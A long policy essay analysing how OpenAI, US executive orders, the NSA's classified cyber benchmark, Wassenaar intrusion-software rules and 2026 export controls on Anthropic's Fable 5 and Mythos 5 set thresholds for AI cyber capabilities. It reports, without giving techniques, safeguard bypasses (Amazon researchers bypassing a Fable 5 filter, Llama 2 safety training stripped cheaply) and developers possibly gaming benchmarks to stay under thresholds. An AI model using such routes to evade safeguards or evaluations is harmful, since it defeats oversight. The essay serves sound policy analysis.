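OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests, judged the results, and decided that its safeguards were good enough. It also sells the model and can change the rules. Its 2025 rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, for example, removed persuasion from the tracked risks, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, called the new structure more sensible but faulted OpenAI for not saying how certain it must be that its safeguards work. The critique concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and expressed moderate concern about the cyber thresholds in particular.

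One clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must announce the change, find that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. The clause could soon matter, because Haigh expects open-weight models with cyber capabilities comparable to Astra's to appear in 2027. A company under commercial pressure would then have to decide whether its own restrictions still served any purpose.

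The argument for a company rule is that it can work quickly. OpenAI paused work within about a day of concluding that Astra might be Critical, and settled the question in 25 days. CISA had not finished its incident-reporting rule four years after Congress ordered it. A company can also test a model months before outsiders know that it exists, and can change its tests as soon as a benchmark stops being useful. The rule did affect OpenAI's conduct, since the company applied the strictest label to its flagship product and accepted delays as a result.

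But while speed is a reason to let the company act first, it does not explain why the company should also make the final decision. After the first pause, an outside body could check the classification, with the power to extend the pause. OpenAI already gives AISI and Irregular access to models before release. Lawmakers have so far taken the smaller step of requiring developers to publish their approach to severe risks, under California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit both.

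## Two US executive orders: a definition in words and a classified test

Two American presidents have tried to single out AI models by what they can do in a cyberattack. In October 2023, Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which described the dangerous ability and added a compute threshold that companies could check for themselves. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which relies on a classified test instead of a description. The test is run under the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Executive orders instruct federal agencies, and can impose duties on companies only where Congress has already given the president that power.

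### Executive Order 14110: a description and a number

Biden's order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in many contexts. The model also had to perform very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. One of the order's three examples of such tasks was powerful offensive cyber operations through "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against a wide range of potential targets.

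The conditions on size and training excluded ordinary testing tools such as fuzzers. A model that found flaws but could not exploit them did not match the cyber example, and neither did one that broke into networks with stolen passwords. But because these were only examples, officials could have argued that either model was just as dangerous.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block the dangerous use. The restricted version of GPT-6 Astra completes far fewer requests for exploits than the version for vetted defenders, but the two would count equally under that clause. The clause made sense because safeguards can be cheap to remove. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

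The definition set no threshold for "high" performance or "serious" risk, so a company could not tell from a test result whether its model met the definition. The duty to report therefore applied, until the Commerce Department set other technical conditions, to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters would cross the 10²⁶ threshold at about 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ is just over 10²⁶. A company can do this calculation before it starts training. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) lists this as one advantage of a compute threshold, and the threshold's link to expensive hardware as another.

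Companies above the figure had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests, including tests of finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The government relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets it demand information from industry. The figure determined which companies had to answer questions about the dangers set out in the description. A worrying answer had no automatic consequence, because the order did not empower the department to block a release.

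This arrangement could miss a model that fit the description but had used less computation. De Mooy notes that developers can also keep a training run just under a threshold, that more efficient methods achieve the same result with less computation, and that later training can add abilities without crossing the threshold. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order.

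### What NTIA concluded about open weights

Biden's order also asked for a study of open-weight models. NTIA reused the order's cyber wording almost unchanged and examined how much risk open weights added beyond that from closed models and existing hacking tools. It concluded that the added cyber risk "remains unclear".

In July 2024 NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them for the time being. Open models raised concern because users can adapt one for attacks far more cheaply than they could train a new one, and a developer cannot take back weights it has published. But hacking tools had been getting easier to obtain for years, and NTIA thought AI might merely continue that trend. It expected the largest near-term effect in phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving up passwords or running malicious software. It also saw benefits for defenders,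 who can run an open model on sensitive data without sending the data to another company, and can practise against the tools attackers use.

That was reasonable given the evidence in 2024, but later events have weakened part of it. Attackers have since used open-weight models for much more than phishing, including the ARTEX intrusions, and Kimi K3 has taken over a small test network. NTIA's remark that a release cannot be reversed matters more now, because monitoring helps only if the government learns of a dangerous ability before the weights are public.

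### Executive Order 14409: the NSA decides

Trump's order followed the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* reports that he postponed a signing planned for 21 May, saying he did not want to impede America's lead over China. The order he signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the government up to 30 days with each model, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

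Section 3 of the order begins by giving the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not define those capabilities, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the NSA tests for zero-day exploits, complete attacks on networks or skill with industrial controllers.

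The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials, including the director of CISA. Read strictly, the order's wording lets the NSA's director set the threshold but doesn't specify who applies it to each model. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, reads it as covering decisions on individual models too. So does the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which objects that the same official then sets the standard and judges who meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

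The rest is voluntary for developers. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that the public may wait considerably longer, because the 30 days come before the partners get the model. The order requires protection for trade secrets and against leaks. It does not specify whether the government gets the model with or without its safeguards, although that can determine the result of a test.

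The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. By contrast, Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing itself. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners, so a small waterworks cannot tell whether it would qualify. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

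Section 3 ends with a clause that forbids reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. According to Just Security, the earlier draft did not include this clause. It limits what officials can do under section 3, but not their powers under other laws. Wilson Sonsini notes that it does not mention export controls, which the Commerce Department used against two Anthropic models ten days later.

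| | Executive Order 14110 | Executive Order 14409, section 3 |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off? | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations | A result above a classified cyber threshold |
| Who measures it? | The developer | The government, with the NSA's director in charge |
| What follows? | Compulsory reports to the Commerce Department | Voluntary access for up to 30 days and a joint choice of partners |
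| Who is exempt? | Models below the figure | Any developer that does not take part |

As written, the newer order has a better trigger than Biden's and a weaker consequence. Its test measures the ability the government cares about, which the figure in Biden's order only approximated. But a developer with a dangerous model can decline the test, whereas Biden's order required it to report.

### What section 2 asked for and what agencies delivered

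Section 2 applies whether or not the NSA ever designates a model. It requires agencies to prepare on the assumption that attackers will get capable AI systems. The Pentagon and the committee responsible for national security systems had 30 days to prioritise their own defences. CISA also had 30 days to issue directives for civilian agencies, and the Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities.

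CISA acted first, issuing Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June (CISA, 2026). The directive sets the order in which civilian federal agencies must repair flaws. Each deadline depends on whether the affected machine is exposed, whether attackers have already exploited the flaw, whether they can automate the exploit, and how much control it would give them. For the most dangerous flaws, agencies have three days to install the fix and must also look for signs of a break-in, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. They can leave some low-risk flaws until the system's next major upgrade.

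This directive contains a legal trigger based partly on automated exploitation, but the trigger attaches to the flaw rather than the AI model. Officials can therefore apply it without testing any model, and it works just as well when the attacker uses an open-weight model or an ordinary script. The directive binds only federal agencies, so the town's waterworks can still leave its gateway unpatched, although Wilson Sonsini notes that such directives often end up in federal contracts.

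The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, followed on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline. It is a joint project of the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. A White House official told reporters that it would stop organisations from duplicating work to find or fix the same flaws, and that engineers from industry and government would check the findings and work on repairs (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). In its launch statement, the White House (2026) promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before" and said that Gold Eagle was already receiving reports, but gave no figures and named no companies.

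Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but cannot order them. At the launch, the administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect its data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The uncertainty about data protection is serious because a store of unrepaired vulnerabilities is an attractive target for spies. In August, experts called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first, Geller reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026).

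CISA and the Treasury later launched a software tool under the same name. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes how the tool takes in reports, checks them, removes duplicates and passes the valid ones to VINCE, the platform CISA already uses to coordinate repairs with software makers. The tool should help with the large volume of machine-written reports, but it does less to address the shortage of people to write the fixes.

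The order also told CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". A waterworks could use such a model to find exposed login pages and factory-set passwords, which it can fix without waiting for a manufacturer. But the order sets aside no new money for these organisations. Its grant provision only asks officials to look for existing funds, which would go to applicants developing AI tools that detect vulnerabilities. Biometric Update also questions whether small operators have the staff to run the tools securely.

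### GPT-5.6: a delay before the test was due

The government influenced the release of a model before the benchmark was due. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The company said it did this at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration gave the go-ahead for a broad release on 8 July.

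The think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, argues that this was in effect a licence. No law required OpenAI to wait, but the government had forced Anthropic's models off the market two weeks earlier, and OpenAI could expect similar treatment if it refused. Outsiders cannot prove that OpenAI waited for this reason, since it may also have wanted good relations with a large customer. But the argument does not depend on a proven threat. If a company believes it will be punished for refusing, a request affects its plans much as an order would, and the company has no written decision to challenge in court.

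Neither OpenAI nor the government published a finding that GPT-5.6 had crossed a cyber threshold. The concern was plausible, however, because GPT-5.6 Sol later helped researchers find one of the PHP flaws, which took about ten weeks to repair. If a preview partner had found the flaw on the first day, both a twelve-day delay and the order's 30 days would have ended long before the fix was ready. A short head start lets defenders find flaws and perhaps disable the affected feature, but difficult repairs require a longer period of restricted access, and the order does not specify how long that should be.

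### The finished framework

The agencies met their 1 August deadline, and the White House then declined to publish the result. The benchmark and thresholds are classified. The framework for cooperation with developers is unclassified but also not public. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft.

The press has reported some of its contents. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), developers can submit closed models for government review under agreed security terms, and the framework does not restrict open models once they have been released. Semafor, citing Politico, reports that the vetting would cover only US developers' most capable products, not cheaper ones.

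If that is accurate, the framework does not cover most of the models that attackers are known to have used through ARTEX, which were cheap, Chinese and openly available. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted by Axios, said that it "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, another Chinese model, because it relies on cooperation before release. That is a fair defence of its design, but it also means that the framework can gain time before an ability spreads and cannot deal with the ability afterwards.

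In September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says officials had shown it to selected technology companies but largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

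The administration has since added a second voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits, summarised in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a 3 December meeting to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. Auditors may be able to check whether a company follows its own rules, but they cannot use the NSA's threshold unless the government shares it with them.

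### Should the test be secret?

Hickok criticises the order but accepts one reason for classifying the benchmark, which is that adversaries could otherwise work out which exploits the government can detect. Some test material is also too dangerous to publish. OpenAI's best evidence that Astra could exploit zero-days came from tests on real zero-days, and publishing such a test would reveal them to attackers.

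A public test is also easy to spoil, because developers can train a model on its tasks, deliberately or by accident. Such training may have inflated Astra's score on ExploitBench. If reaching a threshold brings delay, a company might instead look for a version of its model that scores just below it, which it can do only if it knows the threshold and the tasks.

Semafor's commentary adds that there is little to hide yet, because nobody can certify a model as safe. On this view, the review is meant to give the government a head start on new capabilities for attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. Developers may find that less reassuring, since they would be giving an unreleased model to an agency that also breaks into foreign networks.

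Secrecy also creates problems for developers. A company cannot plan a release around a threshold it does not know, and the government shares its assessments only "as appropriate". Wilson Sonsini concludes that a developer has little chance of contesting a designation. A developer might well have grounds to contest one, because a result from a few attempts depends partly on luck, and outsiders do not know how many attempts the NSA runs or what harness it uses.

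The public may also have lost some of its other sources of information. De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI, the government's civilian testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI did publish its results for Kimi K3 later in the summer, so any ban was incomplete.

The GPT-5.6 delay weakens one defence of the framework, which is that no one needs to know the limits of a voluntary scheme in advance because it creates no duties. That defence depends on companies feeling free to refuse, and it becomes weaker with every release that waits for the government's approval.

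De Mooy proposes that the government publish a screen, based on compute or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review, and keep the detailed tests classified. Export rules have for decades combined public limits, such as the key length of encryption software, with secret methods of assessment. She also wants a time limit on the review, after which the developer may release the model unless the government names a legal power to stop it. Her proposal includes written reasons, a right of appeal and yearly statistics. The Federation of American Scientists would leave the final decision with the agencies but add outside assessors from federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers.

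None of this would reveal any test tasks, so the argument for secrecy is not a reason to reject it. Choosing the screen is harder. A compute threshold would have the same weakness as Biden's order, and would most often miss smaller models that developers have trained further for hacking. A capability screen could use an open cyber range, although developers would learn to recognise it. But the screen does not have to be precise. The government could set it low enough to catch doubtful cases, because a false alarm would mean one more test for the developer, and the classified benchmark would still decide which models are covered.

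## Export controls: intrusion software in 2013, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026

Developers could refuse a government test under the framework of Executive Order 14409, but export law let the government act without their consent. An export control bars companies from sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a licence. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department imposed one on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department did not use the existing export rule on tools that generate exploits, which probably doesn't cover general-purpose models.

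### What counts as intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states, not including China, that agree on which weapons and dual-use products to control. It succeeded the body through which Western countries restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*). Each member must write the group's control lists into its own law before they take effect there. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, the members added tools for "intrusion software" to the lists.

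To meet the definition, software must be specially designed or modified either to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat "protective countermeasures", techniques such as sandboxing that keep code running safely. It must also either extract or alter data, or change a program's normal course so that the program runs instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers and reverse-engineering tools.

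An exploit that gets past the waterworks gateway's built-in defences and makes it run the attacker's commands meets both parts of the definition. A script that guesses passwords probably doesn't, because a password is not a technique for running code safely. So Claude's attempt on the Monterrey water equipment probably did not involve intrusion software.

The rule controls systems, equipment and software specially designed or modified to generate, deliver or command intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. A company that sells a platform for building spyware, planting it on phones and directing it needs a licence, but a traveller whose laptop is infected with the spyware does not. The members also added a control on know-how for developing intrusion software, and security researchers objected to this most strongly.

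### Why researchers fought the American draft

In May 2015 the Commerce Department published a draft that would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. Under the draft, the department would normally have refused licences for products that included or supported zero-day exploits. It received more than 250 comments, many from researchers and companies that opposed the draft.

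A researcher who reports a serious flaw often has to show the maker how an attacker would use it. Those instructions could count as know-how for developing intrusion software, so the researcher might need a licence to warn a foreign company about its own product. US law also treats giving controlled know-how to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Two colleagues in the same office might therefore have needed a licence to discuss a bug if one was a foreign national. Google said it would have to request thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, to cover its emails, bug reports and some conversations.

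Some damage did occur. In September 2015, HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of doubts about Japan's version of the rule. The contest passed the flaws it uncovered to the manufacturers.

The department abandoned its draft and the United States asked the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017 they agreed that the control on know-how would not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The first exemption covers identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it, and analysing it with them. The second covers exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. The control on tools had covered anything specially designed to operate or communicate with intrusion software. The members also narrowed this control, to tools that generate, deliver, or command and control intrusion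 software.

These exemptions depend on who receives the information and why. A researcher can send the gateway's maker a full account of the flaw without a licence, but the exemptions do not cover selling the same account to a foreign exploit broker.

The Commerce Department published a new version of its rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. The rule still requires a licence for exports to every country except Canada, but License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) removes that requirement for most sales. ACE does not cover embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, and it generally excludes government customers in dozens of other countries, including China. Private customers in China can receive controlled items for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. So can Chinese banks, insurers and civilian hospitals, and subsidiaries of US companies,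 but that list does not include Chinese waterworks.

Whatever the destination, an exporter also cannot use ACE if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without the owner's permission. The 2021 rule thus combines a trigger based on the product with one based on expected conduct, and it leaves the exporter to judge whether the owner has given permission.

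### Is a model "specially designed" to write exploits?

The Wassenaar list does not define "specially designed", but the US regulations do. Roughly, a product qualifies if its development gave it properties that are "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled function. A second step excludes some products, including software that its maker developed for general purposes.

Mythos Preview can generate intrusion software, since it wrote exploits that defeat modern browser defences. But Anthropic says it did not train the model to do this, and the model uses the same parameters to write billing programs and summarise contracts. A regulator could argue that those parameters are what produce the exploits. Even then, the release for general-purpose software would probably apply.

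Further training could change the answer. A company that trained a model mainly on exploit tasks and sold it as an exploit writer would struggle to call the product general-purpose. Removing safeguards is less clear, because it only makes an existing ability easier to use, though a lawyer might argue that a version with its refusals switched off is "modified" to generate intrusion software.

The software around the model fits the rule better than the model does. A harness that builds exploits, sends them to targets and directs the machines it has taken over does all three things the rule names. ARTEX, the tool behind the South Korean thefts, is an obvious candidate. But US export rules generally do not cover software published for everyone, including open-source harnesses and published open-weight models. The rule could therefore cover a mediocre commercial exploit tool but not the most capable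 closed model or any freely published one.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, points out that the US and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

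Within days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive personally told the Treasury secretary and other officials about the bypass, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said the White House then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined. Anthropic did not mention this request in either of its two published accounts.

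On Friday 12 June at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but gave no reason, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reposted by News Times. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

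Pressure to lift the order came from several sides. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter opposing the order, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. A customer with employees in Canada sued. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). The members asked for the technical evaluations behind the order, the criteria for lifting it, and whether officials had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

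Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on a new filter. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter also mentioned an unexplained commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases".

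Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Not all foreign partners regained access to Mythos 5 immediately. The government still influenced who got the model after the formal order ended: Anthropic no longer needed a licence, but said it was still coordinating with the government to widen access to domestic and international partners in Glasswing.

### The legal power and the missing threshold

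The Commerce Department did not publish its first letter, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal powers the department cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department notify a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

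A company that receives such an "is informed" letter must comply at once. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive*, the department had often sent these letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually naming particular customers. It had never sent one that covered every foreigner in the world.

No published account of the letter mentions a test score, a compute figure or a list of forbidden abilities. The department named two models and relied on a forecast of where they might end up. In practice, a safeguard failure triggered the order, but the letter did not specify how serious a failure has to be to justify one.

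| | US rule on intrusion software | Letter of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off? | Exporting a tool specially designed to generate, deliver or command intrusion software, or know-how for developing it | Giving either of two named models to a foreign national |
| Who measures it? | The exporter, who risks penalties for a mistake | The Commerce Department |
| What follows? | A licence requirement, which ACE removes for most sales | A licence requirement for the whole world |
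| Who is exempt? | Vulnerability disclosure, incident response and published software | At first nobody; from 26 June, listed partners for Mythos 5 |

Lawyers doubted that the cited powers extended this far. A customer of Fable 5 sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer, but never receives the model. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the department's powers to remote use, which would be unnecessary if those powers already covered it.

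The one earlier attempt to control models came in January 2025, when the Biden administration put the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on the control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, before the main requirements took effect, that it would rescind the rule. The rule covered copies of a model, so it would not have stopped a foreign customer from using one remotely.

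*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the department might have been controlling. The first is the model's weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use the model, so controlling them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees. The second is dangerous answers, which the department could control because export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled products. The third is all access to the model, which the department would have to justify by showing that the filters were too weak to block dangerous answers.

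The 2013 rule might have supported the government's control on the models' answers. The rule already covers know-how for developing intrusion software, which can include instructions for building a working exploit. But Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify any controlled product for which the models were necessary. If the department had relied on the 2013 rule, the rule's exemptions would also have applied. Anthropic could have sent foreign software makers reports of their own flaws, and the ACE exemption would have allowed most sales to private companies and hospitals in Britain.

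### What Anthropic agreed to

In a letter of 30 June, Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to promises by Anthropic, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), which cites a copy seen by Reuters. Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

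Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments. It will give designated agencies early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will tell the government about serious bypasses of safeguards and patterns of misuse, and share threat reports with it before publishing them. It will also provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard.

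The promise of early access goes further than the voluntary test under Executive Order 14409. Anthropic describes its promises as commitments that partly continue earlier work, but it made them while it needed the department's permission to sell its best products. Another developer could not tell from them what it would have to do to avoid a similar letter. The reason for the withdrawal was also vague. Lutnick referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not clear which changes had persuaded officials.

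The most concrete change was the new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws without any bypass in Anthropic's own tests. If those tests are right, the filter did little to keep information about these flaws from an attacker.

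### Was the order justified?

The order's main advantage was speed. The Commerce Department acted within three days of the models' release, without needing a new law or a public consultation. According to Sacks, a voluntary request had already failed. If Fable 5 had given anyone the offensive abilities of Mythos 5, waiting for Congress would have been reckless. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, though not for a worldwide ban.

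But there is little public evidence that the bypass was so serious. Sacks said it made a "cyber weapon" usable. Anthropic said the researchers had obtained only routine defensive work, and that all eight other models it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders could repeat the comparison on the other companies' models if they had the report. The government never published a technical case that outsiders could check.

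A single bypass is also a poor trigger. Anthropic had warned at the launch that its safeguards could not resist every attempt, and it said that applying the department's standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun to draft a scale that would score how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find the bypass. The first criterion alone would have focused the June dispute on whether the bypass took users beyond existing tools, which can be tested. A regulator would need independent testers to apply the scale, since developers would otherwise score bypasses of their own safeguards.

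Nationality was a worse way to sort users than any of these criteria. The letter barred a Canadian who defended a hospital's network from using Fable 5, but not an American criminal. Rozenshtein adds that a ban on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. The department corrected that error two weeks later.

Customers had too little notice to prepare. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that any company tool that automatically sent requests to Fable 5 could give a foreign employee access to a controlled model. Some businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks. Critics quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* said the order had taken the best models away from defenders.

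Allies complained most loudly. The British MP Tom Tugendhat said that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. The European Commission warned against discrimination between partners, and the French president said governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off. In *The Anthropic episode*, a commentary for the privacy association IAPP, Christakis replies that the order, whether legitimate or misguided, was not a deliberate move against Europe. The immediate harm to allied defenders was probably modest, because the models had been out for three days and, as Woodward and Rogoyski concede, basic security failings still cause most successful break-ins.

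The more lasting harm may be to trust. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the order with American control of the GPS satellites. Despite decades of alliance, Europe built its own system, Galileo, because Washington could deny it the GPS signal in a crisis. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran US export administration, says that strict controls on night-vision equipment, satellites and encryption also encouraged foreign competitors. But he thinks loose controls let dangerous technology reach China and Russia, and he sees no clearly better choice. Moonshot AI released an alternative, Kimi K3, sixteen days after Lutnick withdrew the order.

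In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. It has also drafted a bill. Days before the letter, Amodei had called for a power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Favouritism was a concrete concern because Anthropic was already suing the administration over a Pentagon blacklisting, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict competitors' comparable models.

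A short emergency order would have been defensible if the department had explained the risk and committed to a quick outside test. The department did neither in its June letter, which stayed in effect until the department chose to replace it. Mayer Brown suggests that, under existing law, the department could identify the technical parameters that worry it and publish a temporary control for any model that meets them. Developers would then know the rule in advance, although the department would still have to settle whether remote use is an export.

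### China's proposed controls

China has proposed export controls that name cyber abilities. On 16 October 2026 two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Officials cited the danger that malicious groups would use AI to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

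The draft treats attack code more strictly than vulnerability discovery. It would ban the export of AI technology that generates malicious code, adapts it to evade defences, or automatically produces variants that escape detection. The ban would apply if the technology meets set thresholds and can attack critical information infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporting technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery above certain thresholds would need a licence, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), says discovery is treated less strictly because it is used in defence as well as attack.

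Other entries cover the core technology of large models, including their weights and source code. A model is covered if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks among the world's top ten on certain measures. The third condition could cover a small model that excels at a specialised task, but the draft does not identify the rankings, as The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels* points out. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed the parameter threshold, according to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026).

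The draft is still a proposal. The consultation ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the draft as a proposal on 3 December. A source told Reuters that China expected to adopt it by the end of the year. Since 16 October, however, companies have had to register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for use there, including when they license model weights.

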